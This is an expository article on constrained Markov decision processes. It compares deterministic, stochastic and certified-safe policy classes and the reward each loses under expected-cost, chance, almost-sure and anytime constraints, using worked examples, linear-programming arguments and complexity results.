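# Deterministic and stochastic safe policy classes in constrained Markov decision processes, and what they cost in reward

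## Feasible policies, safe policies and the reward lost between them

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that earns reward for a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty and must keep one or more costs within a budget. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) lists routing in telecommunication networks, hospital admissions and infrastructure maintenance among its uses. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act by trial and error, the CMDP is the usual way to express a safety requirement. For an autonomous car, the reward might measure how quickly it arrives, and the cost might measure fuel use or near-collisions.

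A solution to a CMDP is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Many methods search only some of the policies that meet the budget. Some consider only deterministic policies, which never randomise. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) motivates this restriction with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites the difficulty of accounting for a website that acts at random for each customer. Other methods allow randomisation but admit only policies that pass their own safety tests, which may be stricter than the budget. Either way, the search may exclude the best policy that meets the budget.

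### The decision process and its budget

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′. The agent observes the state, acts, collects the reward and moves on, either for a fixed number of steps or for ever. On endless runs a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. The reward return of a policy π is the expected sum

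J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget B to an MDP. The cost return J_c(π) is J(π) with c in place of r. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) states the form now standard in safe reinforcement learning, which allows several costs, each with its own limit. The agent maximises J(π) over the policies that respect every limit.

A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint as stated in the problem. A safe policy class is the set of policies that a particular method's safety rule allows, and it may be smaller than the feasible set. Some papers call the whole feasible set "safe", which hides this difference.

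The occupancy measure of a policy gives the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. J(π) is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the matching reward, and J_c(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Both returns are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, which is why a linear program can solve a CMDP with a limit on expected cost.

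### Classes of policies

In its most general form, a policy maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, start from this definition and define narrower classes. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A deterministic policy puts probability one on a single action after every history. A flipping policy chooses between at most two actions in each situation.

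Whether a policy is deterministic is independent of whether it uses memory. A deterministic policy may depend on the whole history, and a memoryless policy may choose actions at random. Deterministic policies are the stochastic policies in which every probability is 0 or 1. "Deterministic" can also describe an environment, meaning that each action has one possible outcome, whatever kind of policy the agent follows.

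Chen and colleagues divide policies more finely, into "Markov" policies, which depend on the current state and the time, and "stationary" policies, which ignore the time as well. From largest to smallest, the classes are history-dependent, Markov, stationary and stationary deterministic. The smallest class that is enough depends on the problem. In Chen and colleagues' discounted setting, stationary stochastic policies are enough when the limit is on expected cost and costs are bounded from below. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist if reward and cost have different discount factors.

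An agent can also randomize only once, by drawing a complete policy at the start and following it to the end. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) uses such mixed policies, built from deterministic ones. The agent behaves deterministically after the draw, but the mixture is stochastic, and its expected reward and cost are weighted averages over the policies in it.

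For some constraints, it matters when the agent randomizes. Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing each time between an action with cost 1 and an action with cost 0. If it tosses one coin at the start and repeats the chosen action, its total cost is 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2. If it tosses a new coin at each step, its total cost is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The expected total cost is 1 in both cases, but the probability that the total exceeds 1 is 1/2 with one toss and 1/4 with two tosses.

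Tossing a coin at each of two steps is equivalent to a single draw among the four possible two-step plans. More generally, *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites an earlier proof that any policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and studies when finite mixtures of stationary deterministic policies suffice.

Without a constraint, the choice between deterministic and stochastic policies does not affect the best attainable reward in the standard models. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) restates the classical result that, with a single objective, optimising over randomised decision rules yields the same value as optimising over deterministic ones. With several objectives, randomising can produce combinations of outcomes that no deterministic policy reaches. A CMDP has at least two quantities to balance, the reward and the cost, so the choice of policy class can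 affect the best attainable reward.

### Four ways to state the limit

Let C be the total cost of a single run, and let Cₜ be the running total after t steps. For a budget B, four common constraints are:

- expected-cost: E[C] ≤ B, so that the average over many runs stays within the budget;
- chance: P(C > B) ≤ δ, so that a run exceeds the budget with probability at most δ;
- almost-sure: P(C ≤ B) = 1;
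- anytime: P(Cₜ ≤ B at every step t) = 1.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, prefer the chance constraint when the danger is rare runs with very high cost, as in energy systems, because an average can hide them. *Saute RL* (2022) handles the almost-sure case through state augmentation, adding the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can react to how much the agent has already used. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the anytime constraint by pointing out that a car cannot run on fuel it expects to have later.

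McMahan writes three of these constraints in one notation, and their order can be read straight off it. The expected-cost constraint limits the average of C over runs. The almost-sure constraint limits the largest C on any run that has positive probability. The anytime constraint limits the largest running total on any such run at any step. An average cannot exceed the maximum, and the maximum over final totals cannot exceed the maximum over all running totals, which include the final ones. For one and the same budget, then,

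anytime-feasible ⊆ almost-surely feasible ⊆ expected-cost feasible.

When costs can be negative, a policy can satisfy the almost-sure constraint but violate the anytime one. McMahan and Zhu use negative costs to model refuelling stations. If a route costs 2 and then −1 against a budget of 1, its final total of 1 is within the budget, but its running total reaches 2. With non-negative, undiscounted costs, the running total never falls, so the final total is the largest and the two constraints admit exactly the same policies. The same holds with discounting, provided both constraints use the same discounted totals. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to turn a limit on the total into a limit at each step, so that the next cost must not exceed what is left of the budget.

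The almost-sure set is usually a strict subset of the expected-cost set. In a construction by McMahan and Zhu, the agent first incurs a cost of B or 0 with equal probability, whatever it does. At a later step, it can take an action that earns a reward x and costs B, or an action that does neither. If it chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, its expected cost is B/2 + B/2 = B, which meets the expected-cost limit exactly, but a quarter of its runs have a total cost of 2B.

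Chance constraints do not fit into a single chain with the others. Every almost-surely feasible policy satisfies a chance constraint at any δ, but neither of the chance and expected-cost sets contains the other in general. A problem with one decision is enough to see it. The agent chooses once among three actions, with a budget of 0.5:

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| risky | 1 | 1 |
| idle | 0 | 0 |
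| careful | r | 0.5 |

An equal mixture of "risky" and "idle" has an expected cost of 0.5, which meets the expected-cost limit, but it exceeds the budget half the time, which violates the chance constraint when δ = 0.1. A mixture of 10% "risky" and 90% "careful" exceeds the budget only 10% of the time, so it satisfies the chance constraint, but its expected cost of 0.55 is over the limit.

Under suitable thresholds, one constraint can still replace another. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so capping that expected number at ξ also caps the probability at ξ. Wachi and colleagues call such a substitute a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the original constraint, but it excludes some policies that the original allows.

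All these differences come from randomness. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic and the starting state is fixed, only one run is possible. If costs are also non-negative, the four constraints agree for any δ below 1.

### Exclusion and reward loss

Let F be the set of feasible policies and K a policy class. K excludes a feasible policy if that policy lies in F but not in K. The reward loss of the class is

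loss(K) = (best J(π) over F) − (best J(π) over the policies in both F and K).

The loss cannot be negative, because the second search covers a subset of the first. It is zero exactly when some feasible policy in K earns the best feasible reward. (If feasible policies only come arbitrarily close to the best value, "best" means the least upper bound, and the loss is zero exactly when feasible policies in K also come arbitrarily close.) The number of excluded policies does not determine the loss. One optimal policy in K is enough to make it zero, and an infinite class can still exclude every policy near the optimum.

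In the two-step problem above, requiring that the total cost never exceed B excludes many feasible policies but doesn't lower the best reward. Under the expected-cost limit, the agent can take the rewarding action on at most half its runs, so its best reward is x/2. The stricter requirement rules out the coin-tossing policy, but an agent that remembers the earlier cost can take the rewarding action exactly when that cost was zero. Its total cost is then B on every run, and it still earns x/2.

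The result changes if policies cannot depend on the earlier cost. Under the anytime limit, the agent can then never risk the rewarding action, so it earns nothing and the loss is x/2. In McMahan and Zhu's example, x can be arbitrarily large, so the loss can be too.

A class may also contain no feasible policy. Suppose there are two costs, each with a budget of 0.5, and two actions, one incurring 1 unit of the first cost only and the other 1 unit of the second cost only. Only an equal mixture of the actions meets both expected-cost limits, so no deterministic policy is feasible. McMahan and Zhu set the best value to minus infinity when no policy is feasible, and by the same convention the deterministic class has an infinite loss here.

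Every deterministic policy is also a stochastic policy, so the best feasible stochastic policy earns at least as much reward as the best feasible deterministic one. This holds for every constraint above, provided "stochastic" means the full class, with the same access to history. But a method that admits only stochastic policies it can certify as safe uses a smaller class, which may exclude the optimum and even the best deterministic policy. Such a method can therefore yield less reward than a deterministic one.

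Rounding alone can make a certified class smaller. Lu and Yi check chance constraints with a table of remaining budgets on a grid, and to stay on the safe side they round the initial budget down and each charge up. They note that a policy whose total often falls just below the budget can satisfy the true constraint and fail this test, even when the transition probabilities are known. For example, with a budget of 1, a grid width of 0.2 and no discounting, a policy that incurs two charges of 0.5 stays within the budget, but each charge rounds up to 0.6 and the rounded total is 1.2. Other safety rules apply to the agent's individual choices. A shield, for instance, replaces a choice that breaks the rule. The pessimistic shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) does this until the agent's policy has proved safe enough.

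A guarantee of near-optimality is relative to a class of policies. Lu and Yi's theorem guarantees that their deterministic learner achieves a reward close to that of the best policy in the solver's own class that passes the rounded test with a margin. The theorem bounds the learning error. The reward loss, measured against all feasible policies, is additional and can be large even when the learning error is tiny.

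Chen and colleagues call a class of policies dominating if, for every possible policy, it contains one that does at least as well on the objective and on every constrained cost. Under expected-cost limits, a dominating class loses no reward at any budget for which a feasible policy exists. Losing no reward at one particular budget is a weaker property, as the single-decision problem shows.

### The single decision, worked through

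If "careful" is removed from the earlier example, only "risky" and "idle" remain. An agent that takes "risky" with probability p then has expected reward p and expected cost p. With an expected-cost budget of 0.5, the best choice is p = 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 0.5. A deterministic agent must take "idle" and earns 0.

Now add "careful", and let the agent take it with probability b. Spending the rest of the budget on "risky" leaves a probability of (1 − b)/2 for that action, and the reward is

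(1 − b)/2 + r b = 0.5 + (r − 0.5) b.

If r is below 0.5, the best choice is b = 0, and the agent mixes "risky" and "idle" as before. If r is above 0.5, the best choice is b = 1, and randomising does not increase the reward. The stochastic optimum is the larger of 0.5 and r, while the deterministic optimum is r. Restricting the agent to deterministic policies therefore loses 0.5 − r in reward when r is below 0.5, and nothing otherwise.

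One certified class allows any mixture of actions that each cost at most 0.5. A second allows every action but tightens the expected-cost budget to 0.4. The losses in the table are relative to the full stochastic class with the original budget.

| Class | Without "careful" | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stochastic policies: best reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Deterministic: best reward (loss) | 0 (0.5) | 0.4 (0.1) | 0.7 (0) |
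| Only actions of cost at most 0.5: best reward (loss) | 0 (0.5) | 0.4 (0.1) | 0.7 (0) |
| Budget tightened to 0.4: best reward (loss) | 0.4 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.1) | 0.56 (0.14) |

The class that bans costly actions has the same losses as the deterministic class, although it contains infinitely many stochastic policies once "careful" is available. Randomising adds no reward once "risky" is banned, because mixing "idle" with "careful" never beats "careful" alone. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues open their argument with a problem that has the same structure as the first column. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy mixes two actions equally for a reward of 0.5, but a classic shield blocks the costly action.

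With the tightened budget, the stochastic class does better than the deterministic class when "careful" is missing, because the agent can still mix "risky" and "idle". At r = 0.7 it does worse, because always choosing "careful" would exceed the tightened budget. The agent does best by choosing "careful" 80% of the time and "idle" otherwise, which loses 0.14 in reward, while the deterministic class loses nothing.

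The deterministic class has zero loss at r = 0.7 because the cost of "careful" matches the budget. If the true budget is lowered from 0.5 to 0.49, the best deterministic reward falls from 0.7 to 0, while the stochastic optimum falls only to 0.686. The deterministic class is therefore not dominating, even though its loss is zero at a budget of 0.5.

The losses also depend on the type of constraint. Under an almost-sure limit of 0.5, no feasible policy ever takes "risky", so neither the class that bans it nor the deterministic class loses any reward. Under a chance constraint with δ = 0.1, the best stochastic policy takes "risky" 10% of the time and the best remaining action otherwise. The deterministic class then loses 0.1 without "careful", 0.06 at r = 0.4 and 0.03 at r = 0.7, so randomising increases reward slightly even where it gained nothing under the expected-cost limit.

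The loss can also be large when the budget is not tight. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, only the first action counts, and the agent starts in a left or a right state. Starting on the right earns 1 on both the main reward and a second reward, whose expected value must not fall below zero. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.51. Always moving right would earn the full main reward of 1, but it misses the limit by 0.02. A stochastic agent can meet the limit by staying about 4% of the time when it starts on the left, and it earns 0.98. A deterministic agent must always stay when it starts on the left, so it earns 0.49.

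## Theorems for limits on expected cost

In the left/right example, the best stochastic policy earns twice as much as the best deterministic one, although it randomises in only one state. In a finite model with a single limit on expected cost, the best policy never has to randomise in more than one state. This is because the best policy can be found by solving a linear program, and the number of equations in the program bounds the number of actions that the policy has to mix.

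### The linear program

The unknowns are the entries x(s, a) of the occupancy measure. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and suppose there are m costs c₁, …, cₘ with budgets B₁, …, Bₘ. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, give the program in a form that goes back to textbooks such as Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It maximises

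Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

over all non-negative x that satisfy two sets of conditions:

- flow: Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), for every state s′;
- cost: Σ cₖ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ Bₖ, for every k from 1 to m.

Sums without a subscript run over all state-action pairs (s, a). The flow condition requires expected discounted visits to s′ to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states, including s′ itself.

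Every x that satisfies the flow condition belongs to some policy. To recover it, divide the occupancy of each state-action pair by the total occupancy of its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

If the denominator is zero, the agent never visits s, and its choice there doesn't matter.

The recovered policy is stationary, so its action probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the history or the time. Restricting the search to stationary policies doesn't change which returns are achievable, because every policy, including those that use the past, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy and therefore the same returns. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019) build on this fact in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*. Guo and Song (2011) derive a similar linear program for continuous time in *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained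 Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*.

### Counting the randomised actions

If a linear program with n equations has an optimal solution, it has one with at most n nonzero variables, known as a basic solution. Without cost limits, the program above has one equation per state. If the agent can start in any state, each state needs at least one nonzero variable, so a basic solution has exactly one per state. The resulting policy takes a single action in each state, so it is deterministic. Dolgov and Durfee note that the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, always returns such a policy for an ordinary MDP.

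A slack variable for the unused budget turns each cost limit into one additional equation. With |S| states and m cost limits, a basic solution has at most |S| + m positive entries. Every state takes up one, which leaves at most m. Some optimal stationary policy therefore uses at most m more actions than a deterministic policy would. This bound also holds when the agent never visits some states, because the flow equations for those states involve none of the positive entries.

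With a single limit, this policy is deterministic in every state except at most one, where it mixes two actions, so it is a flipping policy. Only limits that the policy meets exactly can require it to randomise. When its expected cost is below a limit, the slack variable for that limit is positive and takes the place of the extra action.

### Randomising once, at the start

If the agent instead randomises only once, by drawing a deterministic policy at the start, it needs at most m + 1 policies to draw from under m limits. Each policy corresponds to a point whose m + 1 coordinates are its expected reward and its m expected costs. These points fill a convex set, and every corner of the set comes from a deterministic policy. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of a convex set in m + 1 dimensions is a weighted average of at most m + 2 corners. An optimal policy lies on the boundary of the set,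 so m + 1 corners are enough. Feinberg and Rothblum used this argument for general state spaces in a 2012 paper. Feinberg and colleagues credit that paper and extend the argument to rewards without an upper bound.

A mixture of this kind can be much easier to store than a stationary policy. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2012) studies an agent that advances one of several random processes at each step while the others stand still. Ten processes with ten states each have 10¹⁰ joint states, far too many for the linear program. Without constraints, though, the agent can act optimally by ranking the 100 individual states and always advancing the process whose current state ranks highest. Such a ranking is called a priority rule. Denardo and colleagues prove that with m constraints, the agent can act optimally by drawing one of m + 1 priority rules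 at random at the start and following it throughout. Each rule solves an unconstrained problem in which a weighted sum of the constrained quantities is subtracted from the reward.

When a mixture is converted into a stationary policy, the weights in each state depend on how often each policy visits that state. Suppose the agent draws policy A or policy B with equal probability, and A visits a certain state once on average while B visits it three times. In that state, the equivalent stationary policy must follow B with probability 3/4, since three quarters of the visits happen under B. Feinberg and colleagues construct such policies for general state spaces and call them "chattering" policies. The conversion preserves expected reward and expected cost, but the distribution of the total cost can change, as with the one-coin and two-coin agents in the earlier example.

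For a single limit, the mixture also bounds the reward lost by using only deterministic policies. The weighted average of the two policies' costs is within the limit, so at least one of the policies is too. Call that policy B and the other A, and let w be the weight on A. The optimum is w J(A) + (1 − w) J(B), and B is a feasible deterministic policy, so the loss is at most w (J(A) − J(B)). This argument fails with two or more limits because every policy in the mixture may exceed one of them, as in the earlier problem with two costs and two actions.

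### The left/right example for every starting distribution

Let p be the probability of starting on the left and q the probability that the agent moves right from there. The expected rewards are

main: (1 − p) + pq,
second: (1 − p) − pq, which must not fall below zero.

If p is at most 1/2, the agent can always move and earns a main reward of 1. If p is larger, the limit caps q at (1 − p)/p, and the best main reward is 2(1 − p). In that case, a deterministic agent has to stay and earns only 1 − p.

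| Probability of starting on the left | Best q | Best stochastic reward | Best deterministic reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.961 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss jumps from zero to almost 1/2 just above p = 1/2, then shrinks as p grows because the constraint increasingly restricts the stochastic agent.

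The best policy also changes with p, unlike in an ordinary discounted MDP, where one deterministic policy is optimal for every starting distribution. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists this dependence among the features that make constrained problems harder. In the example, runs that start on the right earn more of the second reward than the constraint requires, which allows runs that start on the left to earn less. An agent on the left therefore cannot work out its best action from its own expected rewards alone. If it treated its current state as a new starting point, it would set p = 1 and always stay.

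A natural remedy is to add the second reward to the main one with a weight λ and solve an ordinary MDP. On the left, moving earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The agent always moves when λ < 1, which breaks the limit if p > 1/2, and always stays when λ > 1. At exactly λ = 1, every value of q gives the same total, 2(1 − p). This equals the constrained optimum, so solving the MDP with this weight gives the best value but doesn't determine which policy attains it. Ding and colleagues use the name "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that solving the MDP with the right weight solves the constrained problem. They prove that two methods that adjust the policy and the weight together produce policies that converge to an optimal constrained policy, rather than converging only on average. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limit.

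### When deterministic policies lose nothing

The agent on the left has to randomize because it can't tell its left starts apart. Suppose instead that it also observes its exact position u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 and affects neither reward. With p = 0.51, the agent can move right if u is below 49/51 and stay otherwise. This rule is deterministic, but because u is random, the agent moves on about 96.1% of its left starts, which meets the limit and earns 0.98.

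Feinberg and Piunovskiy turned this idea into a general theorem in 2019, after earlier work in 2000 and 2002 on deterministic policies in models that change over time. The theorem concerns atomless models, in which neither the starting distribution nor any transition gives positive probability to any single state. Feinberg and colleagues report that for every policy in such a model, some stationary deterministic policy has exactly the same expected totals. The theorem covers discounted models and does not require costs or transitions to be continuous. Restricting the choice to deterministic policies still excludes most feasible policies, but it loses no reward because the deterministic class is dominating in the sense of Chen and colleagues.

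Matching a given policy does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists in the first place. For that, Feinberg and colleagues need further conditions:

- some policy meets the limits, and all rewards and costs share one discount factor β below 1;
- the available actions in each state form a compact set (closed and bounded, in the ordinary case);
- rewards and transition probabilities satisfy one of two sets of continuity conditions;
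- a function w bounds the size of all rewards and costs, its expected value grows by at most a factor δ per step with βδ < 1, and very large values of w contribute little to its expectation.

Under these conditions and atomlessness, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal.

Two of their economic examples show how the type of optimal policy they can establish depends on the transitions. In both, an agent consumes part of a resource and leaves the rest to grow, while the authorities require a minimum expected value of a second reward that depends on the remaining stock. In the first, the next stock is exactly the square root of what the agent left. Each transition leads to a single state, so the theorem does not apply, and Feinberg and colleagues conclude only that some chattering policy is optimal. For the second, which has a different growth rule and a random shock with an atomless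 distribution, they obtain an optimal deterministic policy.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the modified left/right example, the deterministic rule works even though the right state is still a single point. How finely the agent can distinguish states matters more. If it can distinguish only n equally likely positions on the left, a deterministic policy must move from a whole number of them. At p = 0.51, the best deterministic reward is 0.49 for n = 1, 0.949 for n = 10 and 0.9796 for n = 100, compared with a stochastic optimum of 0.98. The loss is at most p/n, so a deterministic policy may lose little reward in a finite model with many similar states.

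Deterministic policies are also enough when the constraint depends only on which actions an agent might use, regardless of how often it uses them. Dolgov and Durfee study an agent that must acquire resources before it starts. In their example, a delivery company needs a truck for all its work, a forklift to deliver appliances and a mechanic to repair a broken truck. These cost 2, 3 and 4 units, and the budget is 8, so the company can afford any two of them but not all three. The company must pay the full cost of the mechanic even if its policy is to repair a broken truck with probability 0.01.

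Randomising therefore gives no advantage in this model. For any feasible policy, the actions allowed by the equipment it might use form an ordinary MDP. This MDP has an optimal stationary deterministic policy, which needs no further equipment. Dolgov and Durfee prove that for every feasible policy, including those with memory, some stationary deterministic policy is feasible and earns at least as much reward. They point out that the result would not hold if the limit were on *expected* use. An action with a low probability would then add little to expected use, optimal policies would randomise, and the linear program would apply again.

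The best policy in their model still depends on the starting state. If the truck is in good condition, the company should buy the forklift, deliver appliances and service the truck after a year. If the truck is broken, the company should hire the mechanic and deliver furniture. The best policy can therefore depend on the starting distribution even when the agent doesn't need to randomise.

A deterministic policy with a clock can also do better than a stationary deterministic one. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between an action with reward 1 and cost 1 and an action with neither, with γ = 0.5 and an expected-cost budget of 1. A stationary deterministic agent can never take the rewarding action, since the discounted cost of always taking it is 2. A stationary stochastic agent can take it with probability 0.5 at each step and earn an expected reward of 1. A deterministic agent with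 a clock can earn the same reward at the same cost by taking it only on the first step. In this problem, whenever γ is at least 0.5, such an agent can use up any budget between zero and the maximum cost exactly by choosing the steps on which it takes the rewarding action.

### Different discount factors for reward and cost

The results for stationary policies assume that reward and cost share a discount factor. If the factors differ, reward and cost need separate occupancy measures, and two policies with the same measure for one can have different measures for the other. The linear program above then no longer applies, and restricting the choice to stationary policies can reduce the achievable reward, even if those policies randomise.

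In the problem with one repeated choice, let the reward have a discount factor of 0.5 and the cost one of 0.9, again with a budget of 1. Always taking the rewarding action costs 10, so a stationary agent can take it with probability at most 0.1, which earns 0.2. An agent that can track the time step should use its whole budget on the first step, where the reward per unit of cost is highest, and it earns 1. If the two discount factors are swapped, the reward per unit of cost rises over time. The agent should then skip the first step and take the action on every later step, which costs 1 and earns 9, while the best stationary policy earns 5.

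Both of these optimal policies are deterministic only because the budget exactly covers taking the action a whole number of times. With discount factors of 0.5 for reward and 0.9 for cost and a budget of 1.45, the agent should take the action on the first step and again with probability 1/2 on the second. The linear program works again on a finite horizon if it has separate variables for each time step and weights the reward and cost sums by their own discount factors. The counting argument then gives a limit of m extra actions in total across all states and time steps.

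Unequal discount factors arise naturally when the expected cost is a probability. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) limit the probability that a run ends in an error state, such as an explosion in a chemical plant. They assign a cost of 1 to such a run, so the expected undiscounted cost equals this probability, while the reward may still be discounted. They note that an earlier algorithm by Feinberg and Shwartz for two discount factors does not apply here, because it requires a finite model and both factors below 1. Geibel and Wysotzki instead search heuristically for good deterministic policies, maximising a weighted reward minus the risk and raising the weight until the risk exceeds the limit.

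As in the left/right example, a weighted search can miss the best feasible policy, even among deterministic policies. In the earlier single-decision problem with r = 0.4, "careful" is the best deterministic choice, but at every weight either "risky" or "idle" scores higher than "careful". The search would therefore return "idle", which earns no reward.

### The cost of computing each kind of policy

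Linear programming finds the best stochastic policy under expected-cost limits in polynomial time. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem exactly unless P = NP. McMahan credits the hardness proof for expected cost to a 2000 paper by Feinberg.

The knapsack problem shows why the best deterministic policy can be harder to find than the best stochastic one. An agent considers items one by one and decides whether to take each, with value as reward and weight as cost. Suppose two items each weigh 3, their values are 6 and 3, and the limit on expected weight is 5. A stochastic agent can take the first item and then take the second with probability 2/3, for an expected value of 8. A deterministic agent can take only one item and earns at most 6. The best stochastic policy takes items in order of value per unit of weight until the next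 one would exceed the limit, then takes that one with the probability that uses up the remaining weight, whereas finding the best deterministic policy requires finding the best combination of whole items.

Computing an optimal deterministic policy is also NP-hard under chance, almost-sure and anytime constraints. Even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard under a single chance constraint, or under two or more constraints of the other types. Allowing randomised policies removes this hardness only for expected-cost limits, according to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025).

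Approximation is computationally easier. McMahan's 2024 and 2025 algorithms both run in polynomial time for models with finitely many states, actions and steps, but they make different compromises. The table describes their results for deterministic policies, which may depend on the history.

| | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint types | expected-cost, almost-sure, anytime | the same, plus chance constraints and combinations of types |
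| Number of constraints | one | any fixed number |
| Reward | within ε of the best deterministic policy, or within a fraction ε | at least that of the best deterministic policy |
| Cost | within the budget | up to ε over the budget |
| Main condition | polynomially bounded rewards for the first reward guarantee, non-negative rewards for the second | polynomially bounded costs |

The 2024 algorithm reverses the problem and searches for the cheapest policy that reaches a required reward. McMahan adds to the state a demand v, the expected reward that the agent still has to collect. In state s, the agent chooses an action a and a new demand v(s′) for each possible next state, such that

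r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v, with the sum over next states s′.

Choosing the new demands is itself a kind of knapsack problem. The algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the partial sums down to keep the number of distinct sums manageable. It rounds only rewards and leaves costs exact, so rounding errors can lower the reward but cannot cause the policy to exceed the budget.

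In the 2025 algorithm, the agent divides its remaining budget among the possible next states in the same way. This algorithm rounds budgets up, which keeps every option that is within budget. The reward is therefore at least that of the best deterministic policy within the limit, but the cost can slightly exceed the limit. For a chance constraint, the tolerance ε applies both to the budget and to the permitted probability of exceeding it.

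These running times are polynomial but large. With H steps, S states and A actions, the proved bound for the 2024 algorithm grows as H⁷S⁵A/ε³ when rewards have a fixed bound. The first two factors multiply to 10¹² for ten steps and ten states. In the 2025 bound, the corresponding factors are H⁷S⁶ for one constraint and H¹³S¹⁰ for two. McMahan also shows that some such growth is unavoidable, because even finding a policy that exceeds no budget by more than ε is NP-hard if the number of constraints may increase with the size of the problem.

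Both guarantees for the deterministic class are relative to the best *deterministic* policy, so neither limits the reward loss against stochastic policies. In the left/right example with p = 0.51, the 2024 algorithm can do no better than 0.49, however small ε is. The 2025 algorithm can return a feasible policy if the user first lowers the budget by ε, but its guarantee is then relative to the best deterministic policy for the lower budget. That policy can be much worse than the best one for the original budget, as in the single-decision problem with r = 0.7.

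## Theorems for limits on the probability of violation and on every run

Under an expected-cost limit, an agent can offset high-cost runs with low-cost ones, and randomising lets it set the proportion exactly. If the limit must hold on every run, this offsetting is impossible, and deterministic policies can earn as much reward as randomised ones, provided they can keep track of the cost so far. A chance constraint lets a few runs exceed the limit, and randomising can increase reward again.

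### Almost-sure limits

Any policy is equivalent to a random draw among deterministic policies, which may use the whole history. If the original policy exceeds the budget with probability zero, the draw almost surely picks a policy that also exceeds it with probability zero. The original policy's expected reward is the average of the drawn policies' expected rewards, so at least one of these feasible deterministic policies earns at least as much. The same argument covers anytime limits and several almost-sure limits at once.

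The deterministic policy does not need the whole history, because the remaining budget η records everything about past costs that matters for the limit. Wachi and colleagues compute it by

η₀ = B, ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ.

Dividing by γ restates the remainder in the units of the next step, where costs count for less.

An action whose cost is at most η can lead to a state where every action's cost exceeds η, so checking only the next cost is not enough. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, find such states by working backwards from the last step. They call a state potentially unsafe if it is unsafe itself or if every action there has some chance of leading to a potentially unsafe state at the next step. An action is safe if it cannot lead to a potentially unsafe state. A feasible policy exists exactly when the starting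 state is not potentially unsafe.

The same procedure works for a budget if each state includes η and counts as unsafe when η is negative. Suppose a robot has 3 units of charge and can enter a tunnel, which uses 1 unit. With probability 0.001, the tunnel leads to a junction where every exit uses 3 units. The robot would reach the junction with 2 units, and the junction is potentially unsafe at that charge, so the robot must not enter the tunnel. The same is true for any nonzero probability of reaching the junction. If the robot starts with 4 units, it may enter.

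Once the unsafe actions are gone, the constraint has no further effect. A policy is feasible exactly when it sticks to safe actions in every situation it can reach, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. Some deterministic policy that depends on the state, the remaining budget and the time is optimal in this MDP. The construction relies on these conditions:

- the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite;
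- some feasible policy exists;
- the policy can observe or compute the remaining budget;
- the agent knows which transitions are possible, though it needs their probabilities only to maximise reward;
- costs are non-negative, or the agent checks the total only when the constraint does (at the end for an almost-sure limit, at every step for an anytime limit).

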